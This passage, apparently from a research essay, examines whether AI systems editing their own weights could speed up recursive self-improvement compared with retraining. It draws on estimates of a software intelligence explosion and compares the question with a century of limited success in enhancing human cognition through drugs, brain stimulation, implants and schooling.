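The result often performs about as well as a freshly fine-tuned model, but little of an edit may survive a change of architecture. Solar Open 2 has 250 billion weights, and its developers started from its predecessor to save training. They could reuse only 5.69 billion weights, according to the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), so an edit to any other weight would have been lost.

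Further training can also undo an edit within the same model. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, found that fine-tuning erases edited facts much more readily than facts learned in pretraining, though freezing the edited layers reduced the loss. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports that with one editing method, fine-tuning removed a larger share of the edits when more had been made. The results varied between methods and models, and in one case fine-tuning made some failed edits succeed.

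An insight that changes the architecture or the training data avoids these problems because it doesn't depend on particular weights, so it can be used in training each new network. An AI that traced a fault such as Qwen's loops could edit the current model, but it could also remove the training examples that caused the looping, which would benefit every later model trained on the cleaned data.

### Whether retraining would block an acceleration

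Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, estimates how much time an AI could save by avoiding retraining. Davidson considers a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs have fully automated AI research and improve AI faster and faster without more computer chips.

Davidson first leaves retraining out. On his middle estimate, software must double in quality about five times before the pace of progress doubles. If every new model also needs training, then training must become twice as fast too. Developers can use one doubling of training efficiency for this, by training an equally capable model in half the time:

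5 doublings to speed up research + 1 doubling to shorten training = 6 doublings

Retraining then makes acceleration take only about 20% longer, but it matters more in extreme scenarios. If the pace of progress would otherwise double after one doubling of software quality, with retraining it doubles after two.

A simple spreadsheet model gives a longer delay, because it assumes that training still takes 100 days when AIs take over the research, even though software is already doubling in efficiency every month. With typical settings, capability in the model goes to infinity after about 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it, though real progress would hit some limit first. If training initially takes 30 days, the time with retraining falls to 10 months. Davidson concludes that an explosion in under 10 months is unlikely unless training runs become much shorter beforehand, or large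 improvements come from methods that don't require retraining.

Editing could be one of those methods. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, mention modifying parts of existing systems as a possible way around long training runs. In the spreadsheet model, avoiding retraining saves up to 11 of the 16 months, but editing would save that much only if it could make every improvement that training makes and needed no time for testing. Part of the difference arises because the version with retraining uses half its computing power for training, which leaves less for research.

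Training runs have been getting longer, which makes editing more attractive. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2025 that training time for leading models had grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, and expected it to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. But developers choose how long to train, and Eth and Davidson expect them to prefer shorter runs when models quickly become outdated. If the first run took two months and each later run took 75% as long as the one before, the total would stay under eight months however many runs there were.

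### Whether the gains would compound

The compounding premise requires each gain to make the next one easier to find. For AI research as a whole, economists estimate the returns to research effort, *r*, which is roughly how many times software quality doubles when the total research behind it doubles. Once AIs do all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. At those values, and without other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half. The uncertainty is large, and two of the three ranges extend below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that past data show no self-sustaining acceleration when the research workforce stays the same size, so the acceleration would have to come from the extra labour that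 better AIs provide.

These estimates cover new methods, architectures and data as well as edits. A single network probably offers a narrower range of improvements.

If gains do compound, short cycles are a great advantage. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number for improvements, like the one for a disease:

R = boost to later research from a gain ÷ rate at which research gets harder

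If R is above 1, an improvement's effect can grow by at most a factor of R per development cycle, however much research the laboratory does. With an R of 1.1, the effect can grow by a factor of up to 17 in 90 days if each cycle takes three days, but only 1.1 if one cycle takes all 90. If R is below 1, shorter cycles only make the gains die out sooner. Cycles also can't shrink indefinitely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that if each cycle raises capability by a fixed percentage and some step always takes a minimum time, growth eventually becomes ordinary exponential growth. A fixed testing time would limit editing in this way.

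Successive edits might become easier because the network gets cleaner and the editor knows more about it. Li and colleagues asked Claude to add a second ability to an image network it had already edited, and gave it the code for the first edit. Six attempts improved accuracy on low-contrast pictures by 5.2 to 14.5 points and barely changed the earlier gain on noisy pictures. In the opposite order, the second edit gained about as much as it had on an unedited network. But a program written for the original network overwrote two neurons that the first edit had used, and the network then got 1,224 of 4,000 noisy test pictures wrong that it had got right before. Keeping a record of earlier edits can evidently prevent such damage.

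Improving these image networks did not make Claude a better editor. *Self-WSP* (2026) sets up a more direct test, in which a small language model edits its own weights and then uses the changed weights to propose its next edit. The method keeps an edit only if the edited model solves enough additional questions across two batches and does no worse on either. Since the model can try only a fixed number of valid edits per round, compounding would show up as gains that grow each round. For that to happen, the edits must improve the model's editing as well as its answers. Lambert thinks it is a big leap from getting better at some tasks to getting better at building models.

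There are also good reasons to expect edits to become harder. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that researchers can find each idea only once, and that they have already used up easy gains such as removing duplicated text from training data. Similarly, an AI editing a network would presumably fix the worst faults first. Several of Claude's programs also wrote their changes into neurons that the network hardly used, which are limited in number.

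Editing could fall behind retraining even if the gain from each edit shrank gradually. If the first edit in the 90-day example adds 5% and each later edit adds a tenth less than the one before, editing stays ahead of retraining for 54 days and then falls behind. After 90 days, editing has raised capability by 60%, compared with 100% for retraining, and further edits could never raise the total gain above 64%.

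## Why neuroscience has produced little enhancement of human thinking

Neuroscientists have studied the human brain for more than a century, yet no treatment based on knowledge of its circuits makes healthy adults much better at thinking. Sceptics of AI self-editing can cite this as evidence that understanding a mind doesn't let anyone improve it. Supporters can reply that nobody yet understands a brain well enough to try, or has the tools to edit one.

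### Drugs, weak currents and brain training

Researchers usually measure the effects of such treatments in standard deviations, which lets them compare results from different tests:

effect size = (average score with treatment − average score with placebo) / standard deviation of scores

By convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small and 0.8 is large. An effect of 0.2 would be 3 points on the IQ scale, where one standard deviation is 15 points, though most of these studies used narrower tests.

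*How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?* (Roberts, Jones and colleagues, 2020) combined 47 studies of healthy, rested people, mostly in their twenties. Modafinil, a narcolepsy drug, had an average effect of 0.12 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 55th. Methylphenidate (Ritalin), prescribed for attention deficit disorder, had an average effect of 0.21 and helped most with recall (0.43) and sustained attention (0.42). A third stimulant, d-amphetamine, had no detectable effect. Roberts and colleagues concluded that users think more highly of these drugs than the evidence justifies. They added that nobody knows exactly how any of the three might improve thinking.

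The 2015 review *Pills or Push-Ups?* concludes that caffeine, methylphenidate and modafinil improve thinking no more than sleep, exercise or computer training do. It also cites an earlier meta-analysis that put methylphenidate's effect size at 1.4, more than three times the largest that Roberts and colleagues found for any ability.

Another approach is to pass a current of one or two milliamps through the scalp. *Meta-modeling the effects of anodal left prefrontal transcranial direct current stimulation* (2024) examined studies that gave healthy volunteers a single session. It compared their results with the electric field that each arrangement of electrodes should produce in the brain. The strongest correlations between the field and performance were 0.155 to 0.201, which means the field explains about 2.5–4% of the variation in performance. The paper describes the benefits as subtle and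 no greater than those of memory training.

Stimulation may do more when people combine it with training. *A meta-analysis of the effects of transcranial direct current stimulation* (2024) found that, in healthy older adults, the combination improved working memory by 0.35 standard deviations more than training with fake stimulation (plausible range 0.11 to 0.59). Working memory tends to decline with age, so some of this gain may be recovery of lost ability.

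Training has a different weakness, because people mostly improve at what they practise. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) describes a combined analysis of 14 meta-analyses with almost 22,000 participants. The programmes included memory exercises, video games, music and chess. People got better at tasks similar to those they had practised, so someone who practises memorising digits may also remember letters better. But the benefit for dissimilar tasks was negligible, and it disappeared after correction for placebo effects and unpublished failures.

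### Electrodes that help memory and electrodes that harm it

Drugs and electric currents applied to the scalp affect large parts of the brain at once. Implanted electrodes are more precise, but surgeons rarely have a reason to put them in a human brain. Most of the evidence on implanted electrodes comes from patients with severe epilepsy, who receive them so that doctors can find where their seizures start.

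In an early success, Suthana and colleagues improved seven patients' spatial memory by stimulating the entorhinal region, the main gateway to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form new memories. *Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory* (Jacobs et al., 2016) later reported the opposite result. Stimulation at 50 pulses a second while patients were learning worsened their memory for both words and places, whether it was applied to the entorhinal region or the hippocampus itself.

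The effects of stimulation depend on what the brain is doing at the time, which early experiments didn't take into account, according to the review *Neuroprosthetics* (2023). The size and strength of the stimulation may matter too. In *Theta-burst microstimulation in the human entorhinal area improves memory specificity* (2017), Titiz, Hill and colleagues used weak currents through wires a tenth of a millimetre thick, and 13 patients became better at telling people they had seen from people they hadn't. Knowing that a region takes part in memory was evidently not enough to know how to improve memory. *Principled Approaches to Direct Brain Stimulation for Cognitive Enhancement* (2017) notes that most such studies had not tried to produce any particular pattern of brain activity.

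*Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory* (Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues, 2018) used brain activity to decide when to stimulate. The 25 patients studied lists of 12 words and later tried to recall them. In the first sessions, the researchers recorded brain activity without stimulating, and trained a classifier for each patient to predict which words the patient would remember. In later sessions, the system delivered half a second of stimulation whenever the predicted chance of recall fell below 50%.

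Stimulating the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, raised patients' chance of recalling a word by 15% in relative terms. They had recalled about 26% of the words in the recording sessions, so a 15% gain would bring that to about 30%, or one more word in 25. Stimulating other regions produced no gain. The classifier was also crude. It ranked a word the patient later recalled above one the patient forgot about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

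Ezzyat and colleagues also checked whether the best places to stimulate were those where activity best predicted memory, and found no such relationship. Similarly, Hase and colleagues found that tracing a fact to a layer of a language model didn't help them choose which layer to edit.

The brain's wiring seems to be a better guide, and some understanding of it has helped researchers choose where to stimulate. In a follow-up with 47 patients, *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects* (2023), stimulation of the lateral temporal cortex improved memory when the electrodes were near white matter, the bundles of fibres that connect distant regions. The gain was largest when the site also had strong links to the brain's memory network. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* (2026) also relates the effect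 to a site's connections. Earlier results fit this pattern. In studies listed in *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* (2018), stimulating the hippocampus often impaired memory, whereas stimulating the fornix, a bundle of fibres leading out of it, improved memory.

The largest reported gains came from playing a brain's own activity back to it. *Developing a hippocampal neural prosthetic to facilitate human memory encoding and recall* (Hampson, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes a device that does this in the hippocampus. According to Wake Forest Baptist's *Prosthetic Memory System Successful in Humans, Study Finds* (2018), the researchers recorded patients' neurons during a picture-memory task. They used the recordings from correct answers to build a mathematical model of successful firing patterns, then stimulated the hippocampus with those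 patterns while the patients did the task again. Memory in eight patients improved by 37% over baseline, enough for someone who had remembered half the pictures to remember about two-thirds. It improved by 35% in another test, where patients had to recognise photographs they had seen up to 75 minutes earlier.

The model only had to reproduce what a patient's neurons did when memory succeeded, not explain why these patterns work. Venhoff and colleagues similarly used a reasoning model's activations to improve a base model. Copying success may make good performance more frequent, but it doesn't show how to exceed the best performance recorded.

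In a follow-up paper from the same group, Roeder, She and colleagues (2024) targeted memory for particular kinds of content. Roeder told Medical Xpress (2024) that the effect was most pronounced in people with impaired memory and that much more research was needed. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (2026), a review published in May, still calls memory implants largely exploratory because researchers don't fully understand how human memory works. None of these studies shows a lasting improvement in a healthy person.

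### Schooling and iodine

The best-supported way to raise intelligence scores requires no knowledge of neurons. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 42 datasets covering 615,812 people. Intelligent people tend to stay in education longer, so the analysis used three kinds of study that try to separate the effect of school from this tendency:

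| Comparison | Gain per extra year of school |
|---|---|
| **People with similar test scores earlier in life but different amounts of education** | 1.2 IQ points |
| **People before and after a law lengthened compulsory schooling** | 2.1 IQ points |
| **Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school** | 5.2 IQ points |

The last figure is the least certain to reflect a lasting gain, because it comes from children and no study had followed the effect into adulthood. The other two kinds of study found effects in old age, though in the first kind the estimate shrank from about 2.2 IQ points at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83. A dose of modafinil has an effect equivalent to about 1.8 points, within the range for a year of school, but it wears off within a day or so.

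Ritchie and Tucker-Drob call education the most consistent, robust and durable method yet found for raising intelligence. They don't know whether the gains from several years add up, whether education improves general intelligence or only particular skills, or which psychological mechanisms produce the effect. In this respect, schooling is like training a neural network. A teacher provides examples, exercises and corrections, and the pupil's brain makes the necessary changes without anyone knowing which synapses to adjust.

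Iodine is another example. The body needs it to make thyroid hormones, and a severe shortage during pregnancy can permanently damage a child's brain. Public health programmes began adding iodine to salt in the 1920s, mainly to prevent swelling of the thyroid gland, but this also protected children's intelligence. The programmes relied on some knowledge of the body's chemistry but none of neural circuits.

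Iodine helps only people who don't get enough of it. Schooling provides information and practice, which the brain can't produce by itself. Neither gives a healthy brain a better mechanism, whereas an AI editing itself would have to improve its own mechanism.

### A worm and a microchip

One explanation for the lack of progress is that neuroscientists still understand too little. For example, in 1986 researchers published a nearly complete wiring diagram of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly they affect one another or how chemical signals change their activity, and it was not enough to explain how the worm's nervous system controls its behaviour.

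In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested how standard neuroscience methods would perform with perfect data. They applied the methods to the MOS 6502, a chip from early home computers and game consoles. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check each method's conclusions. They had the full wiring of its 3,510 transistors and a simulation that recorded the state of every transistor while the chip started up the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

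First they removed one transistor at a time. Removing any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and removing any one of another 1,565 had no effect. The remaining 385 mattered for some games but not others, because each helps with a simple operation, such as adding two binary digits, that the games use differently. No transistor specialises in a game, though a careless researcher might have called one of these a "*Donkey Kong* transistor".

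Jonas and Kording then looked for transistors whose activity followed something on the screen, as a neuroscientist might look for neurons that respond to light. A few closely tracked the brightness of the latest pixel, but none of them directly controlled it. A method for summarising all the activity at once found real signals, including the chip's clock, but did not show how the chip processes information. They concluded that the methods revealed structure but did not give the kind of understanding an engineering student gets from a textbook.

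"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" acknowledges that brains and chips differ in important ways, and that running only three games limited what the study could show. Removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had performed a single operation repeatedly. But the result is still evidence that complete access does not automatically bring understanding. Anyone studying a neural network has the same kind of access to it that the researchers had to the chip.

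Interpretability researchers have avoided some of these pitfalls by using simpler tasks, such as artificial sequences that isolate the copying that induction heads do. The researchers who worked out how a network does modular addition also passed a much stricter test than any in the chip study, since their formula could replace the network's own output. These successes show that researchers with access to a network's internals can, with the right experiments, understand at least small or isolated mechanisms.

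### Editing and testing a brain

Even a complete theory of the brain would not provide a way to rewrite it. The electrodes in the Ezzyat study were 0.8 to 2.3 millimetres wide, so each could affect a great many neurons at once. By contrast, Astra's fix for the looping Qwen model changed 131,072 chosen weights by calculated amounts. A similar change to a brain would require adjusting that many individual synapses, which no instrument can do.

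Nobody can copy a brain or restore an earlier version of it, so if an operation damages someone's memory, doctors can't go back and try again. Each person's brain is also different, which is why Ezzyat and colleagues had to train a separate classifier for every patient. Clinicians chose where to put the electrodes, so the researchers couldn't simply test the sites they considered most promising.

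Trials on people are slow as well, especially when the effects are small. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as modafinil's, a trial needs about

2 × (2.8 / 0.12)² ≈ 1,100 people in each group

If everyone takes both the drug and the placebo on different days, about 330 people might be enough to detect the drug's effect. The studies of implanted electrodes had between 7 and 47 patients. Researchers also can't ethically try hundreds of risky changes on healthy people in the hope that a few will help.

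These limits would have held back human enhancement even if understanding were the best route to it. They also favour schooling in any comparison of methods, because schooling works through the senses and needs no tool for changing synapses directly. Its success therefore doesn't show that training would beat precise edits if both were possible.

### Whether evolution has already taken the easy gains

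Another explanation is that evolution has had a very long time to improve the brain, so the remaining improvements are hard to find. *The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) says that anyone proposing an enhancement should explain why, if it would be an improvement, humans haven't already evolved that way. The paper calls this the evolutionary optimality challenge. Suppose a drug improves memory by raising the level of some brain chemical. A mutation could probably have done the same, so the higher level may have a hidden drawback.

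Bostrom and Sandberg don't conclude that enhancement is impossible. They describe three kinds of good answer to the challenge.

- **Changed trade-offs.** The brain is about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy. Extra mental energy might have been too costly when food was scarce, but many people today could easily afford the calories.
- **Different values.** Evolution favours traits that help genes spread, which may not be the traits people want. More mathematical ability could be good for someone even if it did nothing for their number of surviving children.
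- **Evolutionary restrictions.** Evolution can't build a silicon chip, and it can get stuck where every small change makes things worse. It is also slow. A mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes about 9,200 generations, or 230,000 years, to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

The appendix may illustrate how evolution gets stuck. Losing it altogether would probably have helped our ancestors, but a smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so evolution couldn't remove it gradually. Bostrom and Sandberg note that an engineer can start from the goal and work out which changes to make together. A similar argument supports editing a neural network that gradient descent has left stuck in a similar way.

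The challenge fits much of the evidence on human enhancement. Stimulants have small effects, and Bostrom and Sandberg warn that drugs that reduce sleep may have hidden harms, because sleep does more than save energy. Iodised salt supplies iodine that local food lacked, and schools teach skills such as algebra that our distant ancestors never needed. A memory implant uses technology that evolution could not have built.

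But the challenge allows three broad kinds of exception, and after a treatment has worked, it is easy to fit almost any success into one of them. A treatment that fails may have failed simply because it was a bad one. The challenge is more useful for choosing what to try than for explaining why most attempts have failed. It also doesn't estimate how much improvement is still possible.

### Which obstacles apply to a neural network

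A trained network lacks several of the obstacles that hold back human enhancement:

| Obstacle | Human brain | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| **Limited understanding** | Yes, even with detailed data | Yes, but researchers can measure everything and repeat experiments exactly |
| **No way to make precise changes** | Yes | No, software can change any weight |
| **No copies or backups** | Yes | No |
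| **Slow and risky trials** | Yes | Much less, though thorough tests still take time |
| **Long optimisation beforehand** | Yes, by evolution and lifelong learning | Yes, by training, but over a much shorter time |

An AI could test a thousand edits on a thousand copies of itself and delete the failures, so a rare success would be much easier to find than in a human trial.

Comparing evolution with gradient descent is less straightforward, because evolution shaped the genes that guide how a brain grows and learns, and genes don't store what a person learns at school. A network's architecture and training method correspond roughly to genes, while its weights, which gradient descent sets, also hold what it has learned. Researchers have been improving the transformer only since 2017, mostly by trying out designs. Its architecture has therefore been optimised far less than the human brain, so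 large improvements to it are more plausible.

The weights are harder to improve by editing because training optimizes them so thoroughly. Bostrom and Sandberg note that natural selection can add only a few bits of information to the genome per generation. Each step of gradient descent, by contrast, uses a slope for every weight. Someone who proposes an edit should therefore have to answer a version of Bostrom and Sandberg's challenge and explain why, if the edit would improve the network, training didn't already make it.

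The same three kinds of answer apply here. Conditions may have changed since training, as when a model that learned from short texts has to handle an endless conversation. Keeping the first few tokens solved that problem without retraining. Training may also have aimed at something other than what users want. A base model learns to predict text, so it may have reasoning skills that it rarely uses, and steering can bring them out. Finally, gradient descent has its own limits. For example, it tends to miss changes that help only in combination. Developers also stop training when further gains no longer justify the cost, a little like evolution not having had time to spread a beneficial mutation.

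An edit that meets none of these conditions, such as a small change meant to lower the training loss on ordinary text, is suspect. The most promising edits are large or serve a purpose that training didn't reward.

### How much the comparison can show

The human record is weak evidence against self-editing because enhancement would probably have failed whether or not understanding is powerful. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives self-editing a 50% chance of working in AI. If it can work, they think there was a 95% chance that neuroscience would have produced little enhancement by now, because people lack the tools to edit brains. If it can't work, they put that chance at 99%. After learning that neuroscience has in fact produced little, they should lower their estimate only slightly:

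(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 49%

The comparison also gives little support to the view that full understanding would speed up AI self-improvement. An AI would have tools that neuroscientists lack, but those tools might not be enough. The microchip study had perfect access to the chip and still produced little understanding of it. There is also no recorded case of researchers fully understanding a healthy brain mechanism and then replacing it with a better one.

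Supporters have a stronger point about feedback. A neuroscientist who discovered a drug as effective as modafinil and took it every day would hardly find the next drug any faster. An AI that found an edit that made it a better researcher could immediately apply it to every copy working on the problem. This is a reason AI might improve faster than people do, but a better model produced by training could also be copied, so it is not a reason to think editing is faster than training.

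Simulated animal brains could make the comparison more informative by removing the usual limits on editing and testing a brain shaped by evolution. If researchers had an accurate simulation of a fly's brain, they could copy it, change any connection and undo their mistakes, as they can with a neural network. They could then test whether edits based on an understanding of its circuits improved the simulated fly's ability to navigate or learn more than changes found by search did.
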